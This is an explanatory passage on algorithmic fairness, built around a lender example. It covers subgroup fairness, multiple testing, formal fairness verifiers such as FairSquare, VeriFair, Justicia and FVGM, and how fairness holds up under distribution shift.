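Suppose each of the lender's groups is half men and half women, and a new classifier approves these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 210 of 300 (70%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 50% |
| Group B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity between groups A and B, and between men and women, but still approve only one in five men from group B. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The unfairness can be deliberate or accidental.

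Reducing discrimination by one attribute can also increase discrimination by another. Brun, Thomas and Meliou report in *Engineering Software to Prevent Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* that a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender discriminated by race 38.4% of the time.

Checking every combination of attributes is hard because the number of combinations grows quickly. Five yes-or-no attributes define 32 groups, so a sample of 1,000 applicants would average about 31 people per group. Ten attributes define 1,024 groups. Kearns and colleagues therefore multiply each group's difference from the overall selection rate by the group's share of the population, and require the result to stay below a limit. For men in group B, the product is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

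The weighting makes the measure much easier to estimate because a tiny group can't affect it much, but for the same reason it protects tiny groups poorly. If the lender refused everyone in a group that made up 1% of applicants, the weighted difference would be only 0.005. Ferrara and colleagues cite this objection and prefer to test each group's unweighted gap.

No classifier that makes mistakes can be fair to every conceivable group, because the people it wrongly refused are themselves a group. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a limited family of rules can define from the sensitive attributes. They prove that finding an unfair group is essentially as hard as learning to predict the classifier's decisions from those attributes. This is computationally intractable in the worst case, even when the groups are defined by simple combinations such as "male and in group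 B".

In practice, an auditor can run the search with ordinary training software. In the lender's case, a model that used only group or only sex would predict the decisions no better than chance. A model that used both could predict approval for group A's men and group B's women and refusal for everyone else, and it would be right 74% of the time. Kearns and colleagues also build this search into training, as a game like the one in the reductions method. In each round, the opponent looks for the group with the largest violation.

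### Testing many groups at once

If a classifier is fair and the tests are independent, testing each of 32 groups separately at the 5% level will falsely flag at least one group 81% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests. For a group of 31 people with a selection rate of about 50%, this widens the confidence interval from ±0.18 to ±0.28. Adding groups therefore weakens each test even if the groups stay the same size. Tang and colleagues instead control the rate of false flags across all the groups tested.

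If the lender must use equivalence tests to show that all 32 groups are within the tolerance, it can run each test at the ordinary 5% level. A classifier with even one group outside the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing, because that group would have to pass its own test. However, even a fair classifier may be unlikely to pass. If each group independently had an 80% chance of passing, all 32 would pass less than once in a thousand attempts.

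### Reusing the test data

All these calculations assume that nobody used the test sample to choose the classifier. Thomas and colleagues keep their safety data separate for this reason, and Huang and Hooker want auditors to set the metric, tolerance and tests before they see any data. Picking the model that looks fairest out of many on one sample, or trying again after a failed test, violates the assumption.

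Suppose the lender gets "No Solution Found", changes some settings and runs the safety test again on the same 800 people. If each new candidate is slightly too unfair and has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 candidates passes. In practice the attempts would be correlated, so the chance would be lower, but still above the promised 5%.

The lender could collect new test data for each attempt. Or it could decide in advance to make at most 20 attempts and allow each a 0.25% chance of error, which keeps the total chance of error at 5% or less. This works if the lender learns only that each candidate failed. If it also sees the measured gaps, it can adjust the next candidate to suit those 800 people, and dividing the error by 20 no longer guarantees the 5% limit.

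## How do formal verifiers check fairness over a whole distribution?

A fairness verifier computes a classifier's fairness metrics from a population model, an explicit probability distribution over people's features, instead of from a list of test records. Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier approves someone with features x and 0 if it refuses them. The selection rate of group g is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = Σ f(x) × P(x | g)

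The sum runs over every possible combination of features, and becomes an integral for continuous features such as income. A held-out sample covers only the combinations that occur in it. If none of the lender's 400 applicants from group B has both a high income and a recent missed payment, a test on those records can't show how the classifier treats such people. A population model can still give them a small probability, and the verifier then includes them in the sum.

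In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) take the idea from software verification, where a tool might prove that a program never divides by zero on any permitted input. For fairness, the population model describes the inputs, and the property to prove is that the classifier meets the fairness limit. They imagine a government agency publishing a population model built from census data, which firms would have to check their classifiers against.

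The sum is hard to compute because 30 yes-or-no features already have more than a billion combinations. Verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid going through them all.

### FairSquare: filling a region with boxes

*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) treats each possible applicant as a point in space, with one dimension per feature. Approved applicants fill a region of that space. Their share of the population is the region's volume, weighted by how likely people are to be in each part.

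The region may have an awkward shape, but a box is easy to measure. If the features vary independently, the probability of landing in a box is the product of the probabilities of landing between its limits in each dimension. (The population model can still contain links between features, because it can compute one feature from another after drawing the independent ones.) FairSquare works as follows:

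1. Combine the classifier and the population model into one logical formula that is true for exactly the applicants who get approved.
2. Use an SMT solver, software that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to find a box that lies entirely inside the region.
3. Add the box's probability to a running total, and rule out any later box that overlaps it.
4. Do the same for refused applicants. One minus their total is an upper limit on the selection rate.
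5. Stop when the limits for both groups settle whether the classifier passes.

Suppose that incomes and debts in group A, measured on a common scale, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their debts. On a plot of income against debts, approved applicants fill a triangle that covers half of a square. The largest box that fits in the triangle, with income above 0.5 and debts below 0.5, contains 25% of the group. Two smaller boxes add 12.5 percentage points in total and four more add 6.25, so the selection rate is at least 43.75%. If group B's rate is 36%, the disparate impact ratio is at most 0.82, so the lender may or may not meet the 80 percent rule. Eight more boxes raise the lower limit on group A's rate to 46.9%, which brings the ratio down to at most 0.77 and shows that the lender fails the rule.

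Albarghouthi and colleagues use the example of a hiring rule that accepts anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus their college's rank exceeds −5. In the population model, experience averages 10 years, and college rank averages 30 for minority applicants and 25 for others. The rule doesn't use ethnicity, but FairSquare proves that it hires minority applicants at less than 90% of the rate for others. The rates, which are simple enough to check by hand in this case, are about 9% and 19%. If the rule multiplies experience by five before subtracting the rank, the ratio of the two rates rises to about 0.95, and FairSquare proves that the new rule meets the 90% threshold.

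Given enough time, the limits converge to the true probabilities, so FairSquare reaches a verdict whenever the ratio differs from the threshold. The boxes also serve as a certificate, because a third party can check that they lie in the right region and add up their probabilities.

FairSquare can take a very long time to reach a verdict. Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 small classifiers on the Adult dataset and made adjusted versions of two of them that favoured women. They tested each of the 13 classifiers with three population models, requiring the selection rate for women to be more than 85% of the rate for men. Within 15 minutes per problem, FairSquare proved 21 of the 39 cases fair and 11 unfair. The seven unsettled cases included all three for a neural network with three inputs and two hidden units. Both adjusted versions passed under all three population models, although the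 originals had failed under two of them. One adjusted version was a decision tree that gave women a 15% chance of having an unfavourable prediction reversed, which lowered its accuracy from 79% to 76%.

### VeriFair: sampling artificial people

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) presents VeriFair, a tool that draws artificial people from the population model, runs the classifier on them and counts the approvals. VeriFair uses no geometry and requires no access to the classifier's internals.

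The difficulty is deciding when to stop. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for a number of people fixed in advance, but VeriFair checks after every draw whether it has enough evidence. Each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result, just as a lender that keeps repeating a failed safety test will eventually pass by luck. VeriFair therefore uses a wider margin that remains valid whenever it stops:

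ε = √((0.6 × ln(ln n/ln 1.1 + 1) + (5/9) × ln(24/δ))/n)

Here n is the number of draws from a group, and δ is the chance that the margin is wrong. VeriFair stops once every pair of selection rates within the margins gives the same verdict.

Suppose the lender accepts a one-in-10-billion chance of a wrong verdict, and the draws reproduce its original selection rates of 0.60 and 0.36. After about 4,000 draws from each group, the margin is 0.066. Even if group B's true rate were that much higher and group A's that much lower, the ratio would be 0.426/0.534, just under 0.80, so the classifier fails the 80 percent rule. The equalized-odds correction would need about 260,000 draws from each group because its ratio, 0.83, is much closer to the limit. The lender's held-out sample of 1,000 applicants couldn't settle that case, but artificial people take almost no effort to generate. Cutting the chance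 of error from 5% to one in 10 billion also adds relatively few draws, raising a requirement of 10,000 to fewer than 30,000.

On the 39 FairSquare problems, VeriFair always finished within 200 seconds and was faster than FairSquare on 30. Bastani and colleagues then used it to check whether a neural network that recognises sketches of dogs recognised those drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as American ones. Two other networks, trained on real sketches from each group, served as the population models. This problem had about 16 million parameters, compared with 37 parameters in the largest neural network problem FairSquare had been tested on. VeriFair took ten minutes to find that the classifier did not meet the 85% threshold.

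The true ratio was about 0.59. When Bastani and colleagues set the limit to 0.59, VeriFair had not reached a verdict after 96 hours, because no margin of error was small enough to separate the ratio from the limit. A user can avoid this by choosing a slightly different limit. It is harder to know whether the artificial sketches resemble real ones closely enough for the verdict to apply to real people.

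Whether an income classifier passed the fairness check often depended on the population model. In tests by Bastani and colleagues, all 13 classifiers passed when the features were independent of one another and of sex, but 7 failed under each of two Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network specifies which features depend directly on which others, and with what conditional probabilities. None of the original decision trees uses sex as an input, so assuming that all other features are independent of sex guarantees that these trees select men and women at the same rate and pass.

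### Justicia and the insurance tree

Ghosh, Basu and Meel, in *Justicia*, show the same effect with a decision tree for health insurance. The tree first checks whether a person's fitness score is at least 0.61. Fit people get insurance if their income score is at least 0.29, while everyone else needs at least 0.69. Age isn't an input, but older people tend to be less fit and to earn more. The selection rate is

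P(fit) × P(income ≥ 0.29) + P(not fit) × P(income ≥ 0.69)

| Probabilities used | Fit | Income ≥ 0.29 | Income ≥ 0.69 | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both age groups | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Aged 40 or over | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Under 40 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

(The rounded figures give 0.19 for the older group, but Ghosh and colleagues report 0.18. They also call this rate the "positive predictive value", which normally means something else.)

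A verifier that ignores the links between age and the other features finds a selection rate of 0.43 for both older and younger people, which looks fair. When it uses separate probabilities for each age group, it finds that older people get insurance a quarter as often as younger people.

To calculate these rates for larger classifiers, Justicia rewrites the classifier as a logical formula over yes-or-no variables, such as "fitness is at least 0.61". A solver then finds the probability that the formula is true, a problem known as stochastic satisfiability, by working through the variables one at a time. If a variable is true with probability p, the answer is p times the formula's probability when the variable is true, plus (1 − p) times its probability when the variable is false. For equalized odds, Justicia repeats the calculation with probabilities estimated separately for people with positive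 and negative labels.

The solver can also search for the most and least favoured groups. For each sensitive attribute, it picks whichever of the two values makes approval more likely, instead of averaging over them. This finds the most favoured combination of race, sex and age without listing every combination. Running the same search on refusals finds the least favoured combination.

But this shortcut uses the same feature probabilities for every group, so it would miss all the unfairness in the insurance example. Justicia can use separate probabilities for each group, but its running time then grows about as fast as if it checked every group in turn.

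### Speed, accuracy and stability

Ghosh and colleagues timed the verifiers on four datasets with a limit of 15 minutes. For decision trees, Justicia took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and VeriFair took 1.2 to 296 seconds. FairSquare took 5 to 37 seconds on three of the datasets and ran out of time on Adult. For logistic regression, Justicia took at most a second, VeriFair took up to 61 seconds, and FairSquare never finished. Justicia is faster but handles a narrower range of classifiers. It can check decision trees, linear classifiers and sets of logical rules, but not deep neural networks, and for linear classifiers it must first divide continuous features into intervals.

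They also compared accuracy on the insurance tree, which has a true disparate impact ratio of 0.26. Justicia and AIF360, a toolkit that counts decisions in a sample, both gave 0.25, while FairSquare and VeriFair both gave 0.99. A verifier would get about 0.99 if it ignored the links with age. FairSquare and VeriFair can represent such links and did so in their own benchmarks, so the error probably comes from the population model used in the comparison, not from their algorithms.

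Justicia's estimates are more stable than AIF360's. When Ghosh and colleagues varied the sample size, the standard deviation of Justicia's estimates was 10 to 100 times smaller. They attribute this to Justicia estimating fairness over the distribution, while AIF360 measures it on a fixed test set.

A stable estimate can still be wrong, however. Suppose half of a group of 100 people have steady jobs, half have savings, and the lender approves those with both. If the two features are independent, the true selection rate is 0.25, and counting approved people estimates it with a standard error of 0.043. Multiplying the share with jobs by the share with savings reduces the standard error to 0.035, because each share uses everyone's data. But if most people with jobs also have savings, so that 40% of the group has both, the product is still steadier than the count but remains 0.25, which is 15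 percentage points too low.

### What the verifiers found about pre-processing

Ghosh and colleagues used Justicia to check two pre-processing methods: reweighing, which changes how much each training record counts, and optimized pre-processing, which randomly alters the records within set limits. The table gives the disparate impact ratio, where 1 means parity.

| Classifier | Dataset and attribute | Original | Reweighing | Optimized pre-processing |
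|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adult, race | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Logistic regression | Adult, sex | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | COMPAS, race | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Logistic regression | COMPAS, sex | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | Adult, race | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Decision tree | Adult, sex | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Decision tree | COMPAS, race | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
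| Decision tree | COMPAS, sex | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Both methods raised the ratio in every test with logistic regression, although reweighing barely helped with race on COMPAS. With decision trees, they lowered it in six of eight tests. The tree for COMPAS and sex started close to parity, with a demographic parity gap of 2 points, and reweighing widened the gap to 9 points. Neither method guarantees a fair classifier, and these results show that a lender can't assume a method that worked with one kind of model will work with another, even on the same data.

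Sometimes one fairness metric improved while another worsened. For race on Adult, reweighing raised the decision tree's demographic parity gap from 2 to 5 points but lowered its largest difference in error rates from 7 to 5. The ratio of selection rates between groups fell from 0.82 to 0.60, partly because a few points change the ratio a lot when a classifier selects only about one person in ten.

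Justicia can also check combinations of attributes, which FairSquare and VeriFair did not do in their published tests. On Adult, the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest was about 0.9 across 5 racial groups but only about 0.3 across 40 groups defined by race, sex and age. Some of this fall is arithmetic, because splitting a group can't raise the lowest rate or reduce the highest. Still, a ratio of 0.3 means that some combination of race, sex and age does far worse than a check by race alone would suggest.

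### FVGM: links among the features

Using separate probabilities for each group captures the link between age and income, but misses the link between income and savings within an age group. *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*, by Ghosh, Basu and Meel, describes a newer verifier, FVGM, that uses a Bayesian network to capture these links as well. FVGM handles only linear classifiers, which add up points for each feature and approve people whose total is above a threshold.

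One of their examples adapts easily to lending. An applicant gets one point for belonging to the favoured group, one for a steady job and one for savings, and loses one for a missed payment. The lender approves anyone with at least two points. For now, we assume the features are independent and that 40% of people have steady jobs, 50% have savings and 30% have a missed payment.

FVGM takes one feature at a time and keeps track of how many points the applicant still needs. Members of the favoured group already have one point, so they need one more:

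- With a steady job (probability 0.4), they need no more points. They fail only if they have a missed payment and no savings, so they get approved with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85.
- Without one (probability 0.6), they need savings and no missed payment, which has probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

The selection rate is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55. Members of the other group need a steady job, savings and no missed payment, so their rate is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14.

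The subset-sum problem is to work out whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a given total, and FVGM solves a version with probabilities. Many combinations of earlier feature values leave an applicant needing the same number of points from the same remaining features. FVGM calculates each case once and stores the answer, so its running time doesn't double with each extra feature if the points are small whole numbers.

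Now suppose that 60% of the favoured group have steady jobs but only 30% of the other group do. The selection rates become 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.65 and 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.11, so the gap grows from 41 to about 54 points. The classifier is the same, so the whole change comes from one link in the population model, between group and employment. Links also make the calculation slower, because FVGM has to go through every combination of the features in the Bayesian network and can use the shortcut only for the remaining features.

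In tests on 100 problems from five datasets, FVGM solved all of them within 15 minutes, while VeriFair solved more than 90, Justicia about 80 and FairSquare at most 5. Ghosh and colleagues also tested accuracy on artificial data for which they could calculate the right answer. With five features and a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, the true ratio averaged 0.089. FVGM's average was 0.094, but the other verifiers gave at least 0.233, more than twice the true value, which made the classifiers look closer to parity than they were. Ghosh and colleagues attribute these errors to links among the features that the other verifiers didn't take into account.

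FVGM also confirmed that reweighing and optimized pre-processing raise the ratio for linear classifiers on Adult, for both race and sex, although optimized pre-processing widened the gap between the sexes' error rates by 3 points. Reweighing raised the ratio between the sexes by 0.58 in the Justicia results but by 0.96 in the FVGM results. The classifiers may not have been the same.

FVGM can recalculate selection rates quickly, so it can also help find sources of unfairness. Ghosh and colleagues replaced the distribution of one feature at a time with a uniform one and measured how much each group's selection rate changed. On COMPAS, where selection means a prediction of reoffending, age affected the selection rate much more for men than for women.

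### Does a verifier really go beyond the sample?

Verifiers calculate fairness over a model of the population, so their results cover people who aren't in the dataset. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as checking fairness "beyond a finite dataset". But someone has to supply the population model, and in these experiments it usually comes from the same kind of records. Justicia estimates its probabilities from a dataset, FVGM learns its Bayesian network from one, and Bastani and colleagues suggest fitting a statistical model to the data.

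For the classifier that approves everyone with a steady job, the lender's 1,000 records give approval probabilities of 0.60 for group A and 0.36 for group B, so a verifier using them would return a demographic parity gap of exactly 0.24. That figure is exact for the sample, but as an estimate of the population's gap it is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, like an ordinary estimate from 1,000 people. VeriFair could draw a million artificial people per group from the population model and reduce its margin to 0.004, with a one-in-10-billion chance of error. But that margin covers only the error in estimating the model's gap. The model's gap could still be several points from the real one, and drawing more artificial people would not correct it.

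Justicia's answer to the problem of limited data is a theorem about how many records it needs. With n sensitive attributes and m other features, the estimated selection rate is at most ε₀ times the true one, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of records is on the order of

(n + ln(1/δ)) × ln m/ln ε₀

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the estimated disparate impact ratio is then at most ε₀ times the true ratio, and the estimated demographic parity gap is at most 2ε₀ times the true gap.

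These limits are less reassuring than they look, because the theorem doesn't rule out underestimating the gap, which would make a classifier look fairer than it is. Overestimating the ratio would have the same effect, so a limit on overestimates is useful there. But that limit doesn't seem to follow from the theorem alone, since the estimated ratio can also be too high if Justicia underestimates the favoured group's selection rate.

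The number of records the formula requires also seems too low. Under the formula, halving a small tolerance would take about twice as many records, but halving the error in an ordinary estimate of a selection rate takes four times as many. The formula also leaves out a constant factor, so a lender can't use it to tell whether 1,000 records are enough.

The theorem also covers only errors in the estimated probabilities and assumes that the population model has the right structure, for example that features it treats as independent really are. In the example of steady jobs and savings, multiplying the two shares gave 0.25 when the true share with both was 0.40, and using a million records to estimate them would not correct that error. A Bayesian network can include the dependence between the two features, but it needs more data to estimate the extra probabilities, especially in small groups.

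A population model from an outside source, such as a government agency, would avoid some of these problems. It could draw on far more people than a lender's own files, and a firm couldn't choose a flattering version. But the people who apply to one lender are not a random sample of the population. A census also doesn't record who would repay a loan, so a model built from it might support a check of demographic parity but not of equalized odds.

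### Proofs that don't need a population model

Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, propose a measure that does not require a population model. They calculate the exact set of inputs that a neural network accepts for each of two values of the race field. The measure is the volume of inputs accepted under one value but not the other. It counts an implausible applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, as much as a typical one.

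They also define a weighted version that uses a population model to calculate how many people's outcomes depend on the race field. In 11 of 16 trials on standard fairness datasets, the network that did best on the unweighted measure also did best on the weighted one. The unweighted measure is therefore a usable but imperfect substitute for the weighted one. The weighted calculation is practical only with a few continuous features, because dividing each of 11 features into 10 intervals produces 100 billion cells.

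If the unweighted difference is zero, changing the sensitive attribute almost never changes a decision. The strict version of this condition is a form of individual fairness:

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂), for every x and all values s₁ and s₂ of the sensitive attribute

A proof of individual fairness holds in any population, so nobody has to estimate the population's distribution. But it doesn't limit differences between groups. The insurance tree satisfies the condition because it doesn't use age, but it selects 72% of younger people and 18% of older ones. Conversely, the lender achieved equal opportunity by lowering the threshold for group B, which violates individual fairness because applicants with scores between the two thresholds would get a different answer if they belonged to the other group.

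The condition is also hard to prove for neural networks that do use the sensitive attribute, because a single counterexample among the possible inputs violates it. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) cites an earlier study in which a verifier proved 19 of 25 networks unfair, proved none fair and reached no conclusion on the other 6.

One approach, called certified training, is to build the fairness guarantee into training. Training can start with a network whose weights are random and close to zero. The output of such a network barely changes with its input, so an existing verifier can prove it fair. The proof took between 2 and 38 minutes on six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. Training then has to improve the network's predictions without making them depend on the sensitive attribute.

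Zhang and Sun randomly change the sensitive attribute in the training records. If the attribute has k possible values, each record keeps its true value with probability e^γ/(e^γ + k − 1) and otherwise gets one of the others at random. With two values and γ = 0, each value is equally likely. The software searches for a γ at which the updates that could make the network depend on the attribute average out to zero. Zhang and Sun report that the resulting networks were accurate and, in tests, fair.

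Zhang and Sun describe their result as a guarantee, but their main theorem proves only that the network is "expected to be" fair after an update. This holds on average over many random changes but may not hold for any single update, and the proof relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small updates. They show that large deviations become rare as the number of sampled records grows. However, individual fairness has to hold for every input, and even a small deviation could change the decision for someone close to the threshold. They consider it unnecessary to verify the finished network, but a lender that wanted a proof would still have to do so.

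A lender can get the same guarantee more easily by leaving the sensitive attribute out of the network's inputs. The network then gives the same answer whatever the attribute's value, for every possible applicant, so no proof is needed. This is called fairness through unawareness. The classifier that approves everyone with a steady job satisfies it, yet still has a gap of 0.24.

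## What happens to fairness when the population changes?

Held-out tests and formal verifiers check a classifier's fairness for the population that supplied their data. If the lender's classifier passes both and then a recession begins or the lender opens a branch in another state, the applicants now come from a different population. This change, called distribution shift, can make the classifier less fair even though nobody has altered it.

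### Four kinds of shift

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) defines the first two kinds in the table below. X is the features, Y is the label and G is the group. The last two columns describe a fixed classifier.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Demographic parity gap | Gaps in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features (covariate shift) | P(X given G) | P(Y given X and G) | Can change | Can change |
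| Base rates (label shift) | P(Y given G) | P(X given Y and G) | Can change | Stay the same |
| Group sizes (demographic shift) | P(G) | P(X and Y given G) | Stays the same | Stay the same |
| Features' link to labels (concept shift) | P(Y given X and G) | P(X given G) | Stays the same | Can change |

Take the classifier that approves everyone with a steady job. In group B, 36% of applicants have one. Two-thirds of them repay, compared with a quarter of the rest. Suppose a factory closes, and only 25% of the next applicants from group B have steady jobs, but people with and without steady jobs repay as often as before. This is covariate shift. Group B's selection rate falls from 0.36 to 0.25, so the demographic parity gap widens from 0.24 to 0.35. The group's true positive rate falls from 0.60 to 0.47, because more of its repayers now lack a steady job.

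Now suppose that steady jobs are as common as before but less secure, so only half of the people in group B with steady jobs repay their loans. This is concept shift. The lender still approves the same people, and the demographic parity gap stays at 0.24. But group B's true positive rate falls to 0.53 and its false positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.27. The lender would learn of these changes in the error rates only when the loans came due.

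A change in group sizes alone does not affect these metrics. If group B grows from 40% to 70% of applicants, the overall approval rate falls from 0.50 to 0.43, but the rates within each group stay the same. A change in the make-up of a group can affect them. In an earlier example, a classifier approved 20% of group B's men and 80% of its women, which gave group B the same 50% selection rate as group A. If men went from 50% to 80% of group B's applicants, the group's selection rate would fall to 32%.

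Real shifts usually combine several of these. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also lists correlation shift, a change in the relationship between the sensitive attribute and the label, such as when repayment falls in one group but not the other.

### Fairness methods across states and years

Ding and colleagues tested fairness methods on the census income task, measuring the gap in selection rates between white and Black people. They trained boosted trees separately in each state and applied three methods that aim for demographic parity: learned fair representations, the reductions method and group thresholds. The results varied between states even though each model was tested in the state where it was trained. Learned fair representations reduced the gap by 10 points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Group thresholds reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in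 some states and by nearly 5 in others.

Ding and colleagues trained separate models on data from California, Texas, Indiana and New York and tested each one in the other 49 states. Both accuracy and the gap between groups could rise or fall. Group thresholds that achieved parity in the training state could leave a gap elsewhere. These tests covered only ordinary boosted trees and group thresholds, so we can't tell from them which fairness method best keeps its effect in a new state.

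Moving forward in time did less damage. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their demographic parity gaps hardly changed, with or without a fairness method. Ding and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that wages rose in both racial groups, so more people in each passed the fixed $50,000 cutoff and the selection rates rose together. There was also no recession in those years.

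Chen and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. They tested which variables had shifted in the same census data. The differences between states were mostly in the features, including race and working hours, while the changes over time within states were mostly in the label. They also give examples of classifiers trained on one state's 2014 data that had become less accurate and less fair with respect to sex by 2018. A stable national figure may therefore hide changes within states.

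A lender that operates nationally also has to decide where to apply a fairness method. Ding and colleagues compared one national model with separate models for each state, and measured both over the whole country:

| Method | National model: accuracy | National model: gap | State models: accuracy | State models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
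| Learned fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

State models were more accurate in every row. But national parity doesn't imply parity within each state, or vice versa. Gaps in opposite directions in different states can cancel out, leaving a national gap near zero. Even with parity in every state, there can be a national gap if approval rates differ between states and Black and white people are spread differently across them.

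### A closer look at geography

Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022) studied geographic shift in *Context matters for fairness*, using 2019 data from the same source. They trained a simple linear model in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico, then tested it in the other 50 places. They compared these local models with national models trained without data from the place being tested. They measured the differences in false positive and false negative rates between white people and two other groups, Black people and everyone else.

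The local models typically had larger gaps than the national model, and the gaps varied more. The model trained in California was among the best. Its median gaps between Black and white people in other places were 8 points in false positive rates and 13 in false negative rates. Puerto Rico's model had a small gap in false negative rates only because it predicted a low income for nearly everyone. Just 12% of people in its training data earned more than $50,000.

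Ghodsi and colleagues then combined reweighing with the prejudice remover. This reduced the gaps for both local and national models, but local models still did worse in new places. Among local models, the combination also widened the difference in false positives between the two non-white groups. The national models still had large gaps between Black and white people in Missouri, Montana, Indiana, Iowa, South Dakota and Arkansas. The researchers tested the two methods only together, so we can't tell which was more fragile.

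Some of these gaps may be noise. Montana's data include only 20 Black people, and South Dakota's about 50. Missouri, Indiana and Arkansas each have more than 1,500, so noise is a less likely explanation there. The national model also learned from many places and from far more people than the local models did, and comparing them doesn't separate these two advantages.

Ghodsi and colleagues suggest that a lender could predict fairness problems by measuring how much a new place's features differ from the training data. In their plots, places that resembled the country as a whole tended to have smaller fairness gaps. But their summary of three states doesn't fit this pattern. The error-rate differences added up to 0.35 in North Carolina, which was the most similar to other states, 0.17 in Idaho, which was in the middle, and 0.30 in Massachusetts, which was the least similar.

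### When a group's base rate changes

Suppose the lender uses the equalized-odds correction that randomly changes some yes-or-no decisions, and approves 61.5% of repayers and 23.1% of defaulters in both groups. Now suppose group B's repayment rate falls from 40% to 20%.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, examine the case where the distribution of features given label and group stays the same. Group B's new repayers then have the same mix of features as its earlier repayers, and its new defaulters the same mix as its earlier defaulters. Because the classifier bases its decisions on features and group, it approves the same share of repayers and the same share of defaulters as before, so equalized odds is preserved exactly. Chen and colleagues noted this in 2022, and Asiaee and Aryan add a detailed analysis of how other fairness criteria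 change.

The earlier formula for a group's selection rate is equivalent to FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. Group B's selection rate therefore falls:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's repayment rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Group B's true positive rate | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Group B's false positive rate | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| Group B's selection rate | 0.385 | 0.308 |
| Group A's selection rate | 0.462 | 0.462 |
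| Demographic parity gap | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Share of group B's borrowers who repay | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The demographic parity gap doubles, and the lender no longer meets the 80 percent rule. Predictive parity also gets worse, because 80% of group A's borrowers still repay but 40% of group B's do. Equalized odds holds exactly despite this difference.

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after a change in base rates only if it does no better than chance or if

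(change in p_A) × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = (change in p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

If only one group's base rate changes, the condition fails for any classifier that does better than chance in that group. (A remark in the paper suggests that proportional changes in both groups would also preserve parity, but the theorem doesn't generally allow this.)

A less informative classifier's approval rate changes less when the base rate changes. The randomised mixture from the reductions method approves 60% of each group, with a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.50 in group B. When group B's base rate halves, the mixture still approves 55% of that group, so the gap in approval rates between the groups is only 5 points.

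How a lender should interpret the theorem depends on why the base rate fell. Suppose that half of group B's would-be repayers lose their jobs after the lender decides on their applications, and can no longer repay a loan. Their applications looked like those of other repayers, so the lender approved 61.5% of them. Group B's false positive rate rises to 0.33, which breaks equalized odds. The demographic parity gap stays at 0.077 because the lender approves the same people as before. The base rate also halved in the earlier example, but the effects on the two criteria were the opposite.

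### Correcting for new base rates

Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction for lenders that want demographic parity in the new population. Their method, TAP-GPPS, has three steps:

1. Estimate each group's new base rate from new applicants, without labels. If group B's selection rate has fallen to 0.308, solving the formula above for p gives (0.308 − 0.231)/0.385 = 0.20.
2. Correct the risk scores. A score s becomes w₁s/(w₀(1 − s) + w₁s), where w₁ is the group's new share of repayers divided by the old share, and w₀ is the same ratio for defaulters.
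3. Set a threshold for each group so that the selection rates match, choosing the common rate with the lowest estimated error.

For group B, w₁ is 0.5 and w₀ is 1.33, so the group's highest score falls from 0.67 to 0.43. Without the third step, a lender that applied a threshold of 0.5 to the corrected scores would refuse everyone in group B.

Because the method doesn't need new labels, the lender can use it before any of the new loans come due. But it needs well-calibrated scores, each new applicant's group and enough new applicants. In one simulation, about 500 applicants per group were enough to bring the gap below 5 points. Above all, the assumption about features must hold. If the job losses came after approval, the lender would see no change in its selection rates and would estimate that group B's base rate was still 40%.

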